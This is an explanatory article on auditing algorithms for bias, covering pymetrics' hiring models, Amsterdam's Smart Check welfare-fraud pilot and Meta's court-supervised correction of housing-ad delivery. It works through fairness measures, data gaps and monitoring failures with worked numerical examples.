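Missing data are a bigger problem. The records give no race for 59.8% of applicants, partly because employers decide whether pymetrics may ask. The researchers had no names from which to guess race, and they tested only positions where at least 30 people had reported it. They therefore could not test 974 of the 1,746 positions for adverse impact against Black applicants, so the 10.6% figure covers fewer than half of the positions.

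Bommasani and colleagues expect their totals to be too low, because they could not count affected people who did not report their race or affected positions with too little data. That is reasonable, but the percentages could be too high or too low, because the employers that allow applicants to be asked their race, and the applicants who choose to answer, may differ from the rest.

The US standard also does not apply to every position in the study, so not all of the 82 positions are potential violations of US law. Only 16% of applicants gave the United States as their country, 54% gave no country, and the most common city was London. Even for jobs in the United States, the employer may have a defence if the test relates to the job.

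### Proxies in the games

In Smith's *Q&A* (2026), an interview with the research team, Sarah Bana said that they had no causal evidence to explain the gaps. Her "guess" was that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. She noted that people living in poverty may approach risk quite differently from people who have always had enough to eat. A balloon game could therefore pick up differences in wealth that are linked to race.

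The 2020 audit gives this guess some support. The auditors examined one dataset in detail, comparing each of the 64 game measures between pairs of racial and ethnic groups. Between 18% and 33% of the comparisons showed significant differences, depending on the statistical test. So the measures carried some information about race, even though the models had no field for it. The auditors were investigating missing data and did not pursue the point.

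Bana also suggested that employers' existing workforces may not be very diverse, which could bias the models trained on them, but the researchers had no data on those workforces. A lack of diversity could explain how a gap got into a model, but not why the model would have passed the release test.

The study doesn't support the claim in Stanford HAI's summary that these tools "increase racial bias", because it didn't compare the same applicants under another method of hiring. According to pymetrics, résumé reviews select only 74 applicants of colour for every 100 white applicants, and cognitive tests only 32. If those figures are right, a tool with a pooled ratio of 0.90 for Black applicants might still be an improvement for many of them. But the figures come from the vendor's marketing paper and concern other people and jobs, so the comparison is weak.

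The records also don't show who got a job. Employers were free to ignore a recommendation, and some divided the scores into more than two tiers. Bommasani and colleagues treat "do not recommend" as close to a rejection because the average position had 2,404 applications, too many for people to read. This is plausible, but they didn't observe what hiring managers did.

### Why the release tests did not settle the matter

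Nobody has published the release-test scores of the models for the 82 positions alongside their results in use. Some of the models may not have passed the standard test, because employers could ask for a different one. Any explanation of the gap between testing and use is therefore an inference.

A difference in population seems the most likely explanation. Suppose a model recommends people who take a certain level of risk. In the test group, 50% of green players and 45% of purple ones reach that level, so the ratio is 0.9 and the model passes. But applicants for a trading job in one city are not a random sample of past players. If 60% of the green applicants and 42% of the purple ones reach the level, the ratio falls to 0.7, much as the invented bank's ratio fell in its new town.

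Reusing models makes such a mismatch more likely. Bommasani and colleagues counted 555 models for the 1,746 positions, or about three positions per model. Different positions attract different applicants, so a model could be fair for one position and unfair for another.

The cut-off also matters, because a small difference between groups has a larger effect towards the top of the scale. Suppose purple and green scores follow bell curves of the same shape, but the purple average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower.

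| Cut-off | Green applicants who pass | Purple applicants who pass | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50th percentile of green scores | 50% | 42% | 0.84 |
| 70th percentile | 30% | 23% | 0.78 |
| 90th percentile | 10% | 7% | 0.69 |

A model can therefore pass at one cut-off and fail at a stricter one. pymetrics tested at two, but employers could choose others. Still, different cut-offs probably don't explain the 2026 results. The researchers used 0.5 for every position, which appears to match the lower of pymetrics' two cut-offs. The match is uncertain because their paper describes the score as a probability in one place and a percentile in another. The gaps may have been wider at employers that considered only "highly recommended" applicants.

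Chance can also make a model look fairer in tests before release than it is. The software tries many models on the same test group and keeps one that passes, so it tends to favour models that scored well on that group by chance. If the group has 2,000 people of each race, a measured ratio of 0.82 has a standard error of about 0.03, and the true ratio could easily be below 0.8. Using a new test group for the final check would remove this bias. Errors of this size could turn a narrow failure into a pass, but they are too small to hide a gap of 29 points.

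### The monitoring that should have caught it

All these problems are reasons to test again after release, as pymetrics said it did. Its written procedure, quoted by Wilson and colleagues, requires a separate test for each combination of position and location. The company had therefore already written down the right method in 2020, and its researchers chose pooling when they published their results.

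Monitoring could have missed the affected positions in several ways. The auditors describe the retesting as annual, so thousands of people could have applied for a position before the first check. The procedure also leaves out any group that makes up less than 2% of the available data. For a position with 2,404 applications, all from people who had given their race, that could exclude a group of as many as 48 people. Where the employer neither let pymetrics ask about race nor supplied the information itself, pymetrics had no data on race to test.

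It is also possible that monitoring worked in some cases. If pymetrics found a gap and replaced the model, the earlier applications would still be in the records, and the position could show adverse impact over the whole period. The published results don't separate applications made before a replacement from those made after it. Until someone separates them, we can't tell whether the company missed these gaps, found them and did nothing, or fixed them too late for many applicants.

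Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors and regulators measure each position separately. They say the guidance for New York City's law requiring bias audits of hiring software does not address whether to do this. Bana advises employers to let a random sample of applicants through the first stage whatever their score, and see how they do. That would also show whether the tool is rejecting people who would have done the job well.

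### Rejected by every employer

When many employers use one vendor, an applicant can also be judged in much the same way repeatedly. pymetrics keeps each applicant's game results for 330 days and reuses them for new applications, and 42 of its models served more than one company. Among people who applied to exactly four positions, 10% were recommended for none. If each position independently rejected 42% of applicants, the average rate in these data, only about 3% would be rejected by all four. The observed rate was still significantly higher than a more careful baseline that Bommasani and colleagues calculated from each position's own rejection rate.

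Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4% (about 21 people) were rejected by all of them, but 84% of all applicants applied only once. In a simulation with 939 applicants and 495 models, every applicant would have received at least 52 recommendations.

Repeated rejection isn't necessarily discrimination or even a mistake. Any consistent method will keep turning down the same unsuitable people, and the researchers had no independent measure of who was suitable. For comparison, they used an earlier experiment in which other researchers sent about 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large US firms. The pattern of rejections there was close to what independent decisions would produce. This contrast is weaker evidence than it seems, because the experimenters had designed the applications to be about equally appealing, which gave the firms less reason to agree on whom to reject.

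### The company's response

pymetrics changed hands in August 2022 and now belongs to Harver, according to General (2026), in *AI hiring tool disproportionately screened out Asian applicants, study finds*. Neither that article nor the report in the trade publication HR Dive includes a comment from either company. The data agreement gave pymetrics 30 days to review the paper before publication. If the findings were negative, it could also start to fix the problems and have the researchers describe its efforts. The paper describes none, which could mean that the company made no changes or that it did not ask for them to be included.

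The company deserves some credit for sharing its data, because most vendors keep theirs private and may have similar gaps that outsiders cannot measure. Bommasani and colleagues fear that their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing, and they want legislators to consider requiring vendors to give researchers access.

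## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare-fraud model

In 2019 the city of Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model that would select welfare applications for investigation. The city tested it for bias before release, as pymetrics did with its hiring models, and again during a short live pilot. The second test found bias, and the city ended the project.

The main account is Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the investigation's method and data. When the journalists asked for the code in January 2023, the city handed it over at once. Privacy law barred it from sharing individual records, so city staff ran the journalists'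 tests on the real data and sent back totals. The results therefore depend on some trust in the city, which could not fully reproduce its own earlier figures. Lighthouse saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers, which largely agree with the city's internal reports.

### A city with reasons to be careful

Dutch authorities had a bad record with such systems. In 2019 the public learned that the national government had used an algorithm to build risk profiles of people who claimed childcare benefits. Over six years, officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the government resigned over it in 2021. In 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that another fraud-detection system, SyRI, was unlawful on human rights grounds (*Applied and Filtered*, 2026). Rotterdam used a welfare-fraud model with 315 inputs, including age, gender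 and language skills (Lighthouse Reports, 2023), and later suspended it. Amsterdam itself had once used a scorecard that treated education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors.

In Amsterdam, a caseworker normally reads each welfare application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the first screening, send fewer people to investigators and find errors in a larger share of cases. The city expected to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as keeping vulnerable people out of debt rather than catching the most fraudsters, since anyone who receives too much has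 to pay it back.

### Fifteen inputs and a long list of reviewers

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up separate contributions from its inputs so that staff can see what raised a score. Its 15 inputs included an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The city tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. It also left out gender, nationality and age, so Smart Check would automatically have passed a causal test for those three attributes.

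The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The city also described it in the public Algorithm Register. The entry, *Researchworthiness* (meaning "worth investigating"), lists the data the model used and the impact assessments on privacy and human rights. It also describes the human checks: one employee would confirm that a flagged application deserved investigation, a second would investigate, and a third would decide on the benefit.

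In autumn 2021, city staff first presented the plan to the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that included benefit recipients and their advocates. The council's comments led the city to use fewer inputs and to drop age, but in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment touched on citizens' fundamental rights and called on the city to end it. The city continued the experiment. Open Research Amsterdam's *Use cases of citizen participation on AI in Amsterdam*, a page on the city's research site, presents the consultation as an example of public involvement. It credits the council with "valuable input" but omits its call to end the experiment.

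### What the labels recorded

The model learned from 3,400 past investigations of welfare recipients. The label was whether a case had been "investigation worthy", and the city admitted that staff could interpret this subjectively. If investigators had judged one ethnic group more harshly, the model could learn the same bias.

The archive also covered only people whom somebody had already chosen to investigate. The city therefore knew little about everyone else, just as a bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice.

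That mismatch affects the cut-off. Smart Check flagged applications that scored above 0.56. Suppose this score is an accurate probability in training data where half of the cases deserve investigation, and the city then applies the model to a population where 7% do. In the training data, a score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56/0.44, or 1.27 to 1. The odds for a typical case fall from 1 to 1 in the training data to 0.07/0.93, or 0.075 to 1, in the population. If nothing else differs, the odds at the cut-off shrink in the same proportion, to about 0.096 to 1, a probability of roughly 9%. A cut-off that looks strict on the training data would then flag many people for investigation who had done nothing wrong.

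### Which wrongful investigations to count

Lighthouse Reports published four measures for the first version of the model, comparing applicants with and without Dutch nationality.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who did not need investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
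| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants do worse on the first three measures, but Dutch applicants do worse on the last, because those the model flagged were more likely than flagged non-Dutch applicants to have done nothing wrong.

The city chose the second measure, the false positive share. It reasoned that needless investigations are the harm and that groups should bear them equally. It rejected the last measure as too narrowly focused on the efficiency of the predictions. The false positive share is also practical, because calculating it requires only the size of each group and the results of investigating the people the model flags. The third measure requires knowing which unflagged people had done nothing wrong.

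But even if the model wrongly flags an equal share of each group, honest applicants in one group can be more likely to be flagged than those in the other. The figures in the table imply that 47% of Dutch and 60% of non-Dutch applicants in these data needed investigation. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants in each group, so that the city's measure showed no gap. Those people would all come from the 53% of Dutch and 40% of non-Dutch applicants who did not need investigation, so an honest Dutch applicant would have a 28% chance of being flagged and an honest non-Dutch applicant a 37% chance.

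### Reweighting by nationality

The city ran the first version on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants 30% more often than Dutch ones, and men 14% more often than women. It wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one.

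The city also measured bias in its caseworkers' decisions, which organisations rarely do before they replace people with software. The caseworkers' bias was the opposite of the model's, as they more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals. So the model had not simply copied their suspicions. Its labels came from the investigations that followed, which could also have been prejudiced, and some of its 15 inputs may have acted as proxies for nationality.

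To correct the gap between Western and non-Western applicants, the city used reweighing, which makes some training records count for more than others. It gave more weight to Western applicants who had needed investigation and non-Western applicants who had not, and less weight to the rest. In later tests, the gap almost vanished. The city did not try to correct the gap between men and women, which stayed about the same. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

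The repair substantially widened a gap that the chosen measure did not capture, the difference between groups in the share of flagged people who had done nothing wrong. A better model could narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far when it writes that reducing bias on one definition always increases it on another. In this case, though, flagged Dutch applicants were already more likely to be innocent, so wrongly flagging more of them was bound to widen that gap unless the model also caught more genuine cases.

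The model already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and reweighing also widened this difference. A spokesperson later said that the city's bias analysis had not covered whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned officials of a similar problem, writing that correcting for migration background overall would not guarantee fairness to migrant women, for example. The totals the city gave Lighthouse cover eight characteristics one at a time, so outsiders can't use them to check combinations.

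### The live pilot

The pilot ran from April to July 2023 according to the register, and from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. Smart Check processed nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation.

The model was supposed to reduce investigations, but it increased them. The applications it flagged were about as likely to deserve investigation as those flagged by caseworkers. The written accounts of these results omit how many people were flagged and how many investigations found something.

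| Screening | More often wrongly flagged, by nationality | More often wrongly flagged, by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First version, tests | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted version, tests | Almost no difference | Men, by about as much as before |
| Reweighted version, pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The comparison with caseworkers is weakened by conflicting accounts of how it was made. The Pulitzer Center article says a person reviewed the same applications in parallel, but Lighthouse's account of its method says the model had fully replaced the old process, so the city could no longer compare the two. Both may be describing the employee who, under the procedure in the register, checked applications after the model had flagged them. That check would safeguard applicants, but it would not show whom a caseworker working alone would have picked, so the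 comparison would have to be with caseworkers' earlier results.

### Why the correction did not carry over

It is well established that the training cases differed greatly from ordinary applications, and that a version of the model that looked fair by nationality on older data did not look fair on new data. Lighthouse says it is hard to tell what caused the decline in performance, and the published totals are not enough to determine it.

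Lighthouse thinks the extra investigations happened because the cut-off was too low, which fits the calculation above, and that the city could have fixed this by raising it. A higher cut-off would not necessarily have removed the bias.

Reweighing may have overcorrected, since a correction fitted to one population can be too large for another. Suppose the unadjusted model wrongly flags 14% of Dutch applicants and 18% of non-Dutch applicants in the old data, and reweighing raises the Dutch share by two percentage points and lowers the non-Dutch share by two. Both shares become 16%. If the unadjusted model would have wrongly flagged 15% of each group among the new applicants, the same adjustment would result in 17% for Dutch applicants and 13% for non-Dutch applicants. This example is simplified, because real weights don't shift the shares by a fixed amount.

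Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, showed by simulation how reweighing moves errors between groups. They tested six types of model on data in which one group truly had more positive cases. Reweighing narrowed the gap in missed cases, partly by making the model miss more cases in the group with more positives. When that group was a minority, about three quarters of the improvement came from these extra misses, while overall accuracy barely changed. In a fraud model a positive prediction counts against the applicant, so a similar shift would spare non-Dutch applicants and burden Dutch ones. The simulation was not about Amsterdam, however, and it doesn't explain why the model looked balanced in the city's tests but not in the pilot.

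Overshooting is also a poor explanation for the change by sex. The city had not reweighted by sex. Men still fared worse in the tests, but women fared worse in the pilot, so something besides the weights probably changed.

One possible explanation is that people who applied in the summer of 2023 differed from those who applied in 2021 and early 2022 in ways that affected the 15 inputs.

The difference may also have come from the people who judged the flags. A flag counts as wrong only if someone decides that the application did not deserve investigation. Experts made that decision in the earlier test, where it had no consequences, and staff made it in the pilot as part of their normal work. If those staff cleared women and Dutch nationals more readily, the model would appear to flag these groups wrongly more often, even if its behaviour had not changed. The pilot's biases are in the same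 directions as the caseworkers', which is consistent with this explanation but far from proof of it.

The difference could also be due to chance. Suppose 800 of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A rate 22% higher for women would mean 98 women and 80 men were wrongly flagged. Chance could easily produce that gap of 2.2 percentage points, which has a standard error of about 1.6. With the same 22% difference, the rate for men would have to be nearly 20% for the gap to be statistically significant by the usual test.

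With 1,600 applications, the pilot was also probably too small to show that the model did not discriminate. Even if the rates for men and women had both been 10%, the margin of error would have been about 3 points either way, so the true rate for women could still have been 30% higher. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that "this is not discriminating".

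### Stopping as a result

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council in late November 2023 that he was ending the pilot. De Koning and others had wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. Groot Wassink later said that he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot in which the algorithm showed "enormous bias", and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the whole project to autumn 2024.

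One reading is that careful engineering failed. The city had followed nearly all the standard advice on responsible AI and spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The resulting model was no better than a caseworker at finding applications that deserved investigation, and the city could not show that the model was fair. Elisabeth IJmker, a council member from the Green Party, recalled a colleague's suggestion that the money could have paid for more staff to contact people in person.

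There is also a good case that the engineering worked, because the tests led the city to stop before the model had screened many more people. The city had chosen its measure in advance, knew how its caseworkers performed, limited the trial and had an official with the power to end it. In data covering four years, Bommasani and colleagues found hiring models at pymetrics with large gaps.

The bias result alone was weak evidence because chance might explain it, but the city could justify stopping without proving bias. A model that leads to more investigations without finding errors at a higher rate does not serve its main purpose, even if it treats every group alike. Groot Wassink also gave political risk as a major reason for stopping, so another city with the same results might have continued. The people whom the model wrongly flagged during the pilot had already faced the possibility of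 a real investigation.

After stopping Smart Check, the city went back to caseworkers who, by its own analysis, more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called this "a decision to go back to the analog process", with its own biases. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the existing system discriminated and added that the council had always said so.

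In *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a 2024 draft letter from Gemeente Amsterdam to the city council, Groot Wassink wrote that the city could not prevent bias altogether because everyone has it. The letter announced a trial that would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion. Random checks would be a real advance because they show how often errors occur among people nobody suspects, and Smart Check's training data lacked this information. The city had also promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times.

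The public record of the experiment is also incomplete. When the city last updated its Algorithm Register entry, in September 2025, it marked Smart Check as out of use. It kept the statement that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics, but did not include the pilot's results.

### Should the city have tried at all?

De Zwart thought the problems were "unfixable". He questioned whether a government may use data on past behaviour to predict what its citizens will do, a question that testing for bias cannot settle. Henk Kroon of the Amsterdam Welfare Association feared that officials would "hide themselves behind digital walls", making mistakes harder to correct.

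The Participation Council argued that the model was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. At that rate, 1,000 applications would include 30 fraudulent ones. A model that caught 80% of these and wrongly flagged 10% of the others would flag 24 fraudulent applications and 97 honest ones, so about four out of five flags would be wrong. This is a strong argument against a fraud detector, but it applies less directly to Smart Check, which looked for any application that deserved investigation, including those with honest mistakes. However, a home visit is harder to justify for an honest mistake than for fraud.

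Amnesty International takes the objection furthest, calling for a ban on risk-profiling algorithms in government and for public bodies to stop using them now (van Trigt, 2026, *Amnesty International*). Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit that reviews such systems, would allow the profiling of welfare recipients under strict conditions. But extra safeguards may not persuade the people affected. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study in which a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly increased benefit recipients' trust in AI decisions, and they still fundamentally rejected such decisions.

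The city argued that it already screened every applicant and that the people who did the screening had their own biases. It said a better screen would spare some applicants a needless investigation, and a person would still make every decision. De Koning doubted that the council would ever have agreed, because there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefit system. In October 2023, the city's executive told its audit office that giving up algorithms in general was neither entirely possible nor desirable. Gemeente Amsterdam (2023) cites parking checks as a useful case. After the joint investigation appeared, a spokesperson said that Amsterdam tries not to punish people for mistakes but that national law obliges municipalities to do so.

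The best part of this defence depended on Smart Check doing better than caseworkers, and in the pilot it didn't. De Zwart's objection would have stood even if the model had been accurate and fair. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, now says of using AI to evaluate welfare applicants, "We're not going to do that anymore." De Zwart suggested using the technology instead to find people who are entitled to benefits but have never applied. A false alarm there might lead to an unnecessary letter rather than an investigation.

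## Meta's housing advertisements: a correction under court supervision

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, corrects the delivery of housing advertisements while they are running. Amsterdam corrected its welfare model only once, using old records, and the correction did not carry over to new applicants. Meta's software repeatedly compares the people who have seen an advertisement with those who could have seen it, then adjusts the advertiser's bids to reduce the difference between the two groups. A court settlement that was due to run until June 2026 set numerical targets for the results.

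### How a broad audience becomes a narrow one

Suppose a landlord asks Facebook to advertise flats to every adult in a city. The budget covers only some of them, so Meta's software has to choose. Whenever someone is about to see an advertisement, all those aimed at that person compete in an auction. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula for an advertisement's score:

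total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that this viewer will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the advertisement. If the software predicts that green viewers are more likely to click, the advertisement will win more auctions for green viewers and fewer purple viewers will see it, even though the landlord asked to reach everyone. Meta (2023) acknowledged that people's interests and activity could affect delivery in this way even when advertisers can't target by age, gender or postcode.

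In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta in the department's first case against algorithmic discrimination under the Fair Housing Act. The complaint covered the targeting options Meta offered, a tool for finding people who resembled an advertiser's existing customers, and the algorithms that decided who saw each ad. The department alleged that these algorithms relied partly on protected characteristics.

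The court approved a settlement six days later. According to the Justice Department's summary of the case, Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum at the time. It stopped using the customer-resemblance tool for housing advertisements and agreed not to offer housing advertisers targeting options related to protected characteristics. It also agreed to build what became the Variance Reduction System. This duty to change its delivery system mattered far more than the penalty, which was tiny for a company of Meta's size. Meta denied any wrongdoing.

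### Measuring the gap

*Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) explains how Meta's engineers built the system. The system starts with the eligible audience, which is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one advertisement on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. It weights each person by the number of advertisements they saw, so someone who saw 300 counts three times as much as someone who saw 100.

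The software then calculates each group's share of the advertisement's impressions, where an impression is one display to one person. The "variance", which differs from variance in statistics, is half the sum of the differences between the two sets of shares. The table shows a hypothetical advertisement with 1,000 impressions.

| Group | Share of eligible audience | Share of impressions | Difference | Second share divided by first |
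|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 55% | 62% | 7 points | 1.13 |
| Hispanic | 20% | 17% | 3 points | 0.85 |
| Black | 15% | 11% | 4 points | 0.73 |
| Other | 10% | 10% | 0 | 1.00 |

The differences add up to 14 points, and the variance is half that, 7%. To match the eligible audience, Meta would have had to show 70 of the 1,000 impressions to Black and Hispanic people instead of white people.

The settlement uses limits of 10% and 5%, and this advertisement meets only the 10% limit. But relative to their numbers, Black people received only 65% as much exposure as white people (0.73 / 1.13), which would fail the four-fifths rule if it applied. Variance is an especially weak measure for small groups. If a group makes up 5% of the eligible audience and never sees the advertisement, the variance can still be only 5%.

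### Estimating race from names and places

Meta takes people's sex from their profiles but has no record of their race. It estimates race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, a method that combines census statistics on surnames and postcodes. Suppose half the people with a surname are purple and half are green, and a postcode contains three in every 10,000 of the country's purple people and one in every 10,000 of the country's green people. The odds that someone with that surname and postcode is purple are then 3 to 1, a probability of 75%.

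Meta assigns a person to a group if the probability that they belong to it is above 50%, according to Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), a report by the settlement's outside reviewer. Meta would therefore count this person as purple, with a one in four chance of being wrong.

Such errors can hide a skew. Suppose the eligible audience is half green and half purple, but 65% of impressions go to green people, a true variance of 15%. If the method misclassifies 20% of each group at random, the measured green share of impressions is 0.8 × 65% + 0.2 × 35%, or 59%. The eligible audience still appears evenly split, so the measured variance is 9%, which is within the 10% limit.

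Meta also adds random noise to the counts, a technique called differential privacy, to stop anyone from working out an individual's estimated race from the totals. The software counts each batch of impressions by group, adds noise to each count and updates the running totals. If a batch has 100 impressions and the noise is typically about 10, the typical error after the first batch is about 10%. After 100 batches, it is about 100 in 10,000 impressions, or 1%, because the errors partly cancel. Noise therefore matters most for advertisements with few impressions and at the start of a campaign.

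Imana and colleagues criticise Meta for not publishing the real batch size or noise level. In a test on invented data, Guidehouse had Meta process the same advertisements 30 times. The measured variance of one advertisement ranged from 3.1% to 14.1%, although its delivery was the same each time. The noise made almost no difference to the average across all advertisements.

### Adjusting the bids

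Before each auction, the software runs two controllers, which are small models trained to correct the gap. One handles sex and the other handles race. Each receives only the direction of the gap, such as "too few women so far", and a numerical summary of the potential viewer's activity on Meta's platforms. The software raises the bid only if both controllers signal an increase.

Suppose an advertisement's bid, adjusted for the chance of a click, is worth 4 and its quality score is 2. Its total is 6, so it loses to a rival with a total of 7. Multiplying the bid by 1.3 raises the total to 7.2, and the advertisement wins. Meta uses a fixed multiplier, which it chose based on past auctions so that a raised bid would win about 40% of the time. In a stronger version, the software lowers the bid whenever it doesn't raise it.

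The controllers never receive anyone's race or sex, but training rewards them for raising bids for people in under-served groups. To do this well, they must learn which patterns of activity go with race and sex, so the activity summary serves as a deliberate proxy for both. A bank that did the same with loans might face a claim of disparate treatment. Meta, however, built its system under a settlement with the government, and in January 2023 the Justice Department concluded that the system would substantially reduce the gaps.

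Timmaraju and colleagues tested both versions on live advertisements for two weeks. The stronger version reduced the share of advertisements with a variance above 10% by 76% for sex and 54% for race, compared with 54% and 30% for the version that only raised bids. Timmaraju and colleagues don't give the starting shares. If, for example, 40% of advertisements had exceeded the limit for race, about 18% would still have exceeded it with the stronger version.

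### The targets and the outside reviewer

The settlement sets targets for coverage, the share of housing advertisements whose variance is within each limit. The targets rose in three steps during 2023 and then stayed the same. The table shows the targets for advertisements with at least 300 impressions and the results from Guidehouse's fifth report.

| Limit on variance | By April 2023 | By August 2023 | From December 2023 | Achieved, May–August 2024 |
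|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 80.6% | 84.8% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| Sex, 5% | 68.5% | 73.4% | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 69.7% | 74.0% | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 48.5% | 52.6% | 56.8% | 64.0% |

Meta met the targets in all five periods for which the Justice Department lists a report. The margin was narrow in late 2023, when Guidehouse found 81.3% and 58.8% for race against targets of 80.1% and 56.8%. Even the final targets allow about a fifth of housing advertisements to exceed the 10% limit for race.

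Meta proposed and pays the reviewer, Guidehouse, subject to the Justice Department's consent. Guidehouse recalculated the coverage from totals that Meta supplied for each advertisement, and its figures matched Meta's exactly. This confirms the arithmetic but not the underlying counts. Guidehouse also tested the method itself by creating 10 million invented users and checking how Meta's software sampled them and estimated their race. That test couldn't show whether Meta had correctly reported what real people saw.

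Guidehouse also used the invented data to test the 50% cut-off for assigning race, which it considered reasonable. Raising the cut-off to 60% lowered coverage by 1.9 points at the 5% limit and raised it by 1.9 points at the 10% limit. A fall of that size would have erased nearly all of Meta's margin at the 5% limit in late 2023, but by mid-2024 the margin was more than 7 points.

The targets also do not cover the complaint's allegations of discrimination by religion, disability, national origin and family status. The system measures only sex and estimated race, and measures each separately, so it could miss a gap specific to Black women.

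### An independent test

Imana and colleagues ran their own advertisements as ordinary customers. They couldn't switch the system off for a housing advertisement, so they used six advertisements for other things, including golf, a hair product and two universities. They ran each one both with a false declaration that it was for housing, which turns the system on, and without one. They made 36 such comparisons, spending $20 on each advertisement, and drew their audiences from North Carolina voter records, which include race.

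Without the system, the variance for race was above 10% in all 18 comparisons. With it, the variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The variance for sex was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 comparisons without the system.

These results partly depend on how the researchers estimated the eligible audience. They couldn't see Meta's figures, so they used the average audience of the corrected advertisements, which makes those advertisements look close to the target almost by definition. But a separate estimate, based on the number of voters Meta had matched to accounts, gave nearly the same shares, so the system does seem to work as designed for housing.

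According to *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023), Meta extended the system to US employment and credit advertisements in October 2023. But the settlement's targets don't apply to those advertisements. Imana and colleagues declared the hair advertisement under each category in turn, for an audience that was about 42% Black.

| Declared as | Share of impressions that went to Black users |
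|---|---|
| Nothing (system off) | 60–65% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

This is the case's best evidence that enforceable targets matter, because Meta says it uses the same system for all three categories. But it comes from only one advertisement shown to three audiences, so it doesn't show how most job advertisements fare.

With the system on, advertisements also reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching each thousand people cost 12% more. In four of six comparisons for the hair advertisement, both groups saw it less, a case of levelling down. The versions with and without the system ran on different audiences, so competition from other advertisers may account for some of the difference.

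As an alternative, Imana and colleagues split the $20 into four campaigns of $5, one for each combination of sex and race. This reached more people in every group than Meta's system did. But the settlement stops housing advertisers from openly targeting people by race and sex. Meta could split the budget itself using estimated race, although that would make its use of race more explicit than it is now.

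The targets give an advertisement with 1,000 impressions the same weight as one with a million, which may be a loophole. In a sample of about 33,000 political advertisements, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of impressions, so Meta could in principle meet the 10% target for race while leaving most impressions uncorrected. There is no evidence that it did. Coverage was slightly higher for housing advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions, but that category includes both modest and huge campaigns.

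### After the supervision period

The settlement's term was due to end on June 27, 2026, and it is unclear whether Meta still uses the system. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) described it in July 2025 as in use for all advertisements that advertisers label as housing, employment or credit. The last public results are in the fifth report, which covers the period to August 2024. The Justice Department last updated its case page in January 2025. Meta promised in December 2023 to post future reports on its own page, but that page has no later entries.

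The Fair Housing Act still applies to Meta, but the settlement no longer sets a numerical target that a court can enforce. Even if the system is still running, the results for employment and credit suggest that Meta could let it correct less.

### Is equal exposure the right aim?

The system compares delivery with the audience the advertiser chose, so it corrects only the skew that Meta's own software adds. If a landlord advertises only around a mostly green suburb, mostly green people will see the advertisement, and the variance can still be zero. Counting impressions rather than people is another weakness. Imana and colleagues point out that showing an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly equal. Counting the people reached would fix this.

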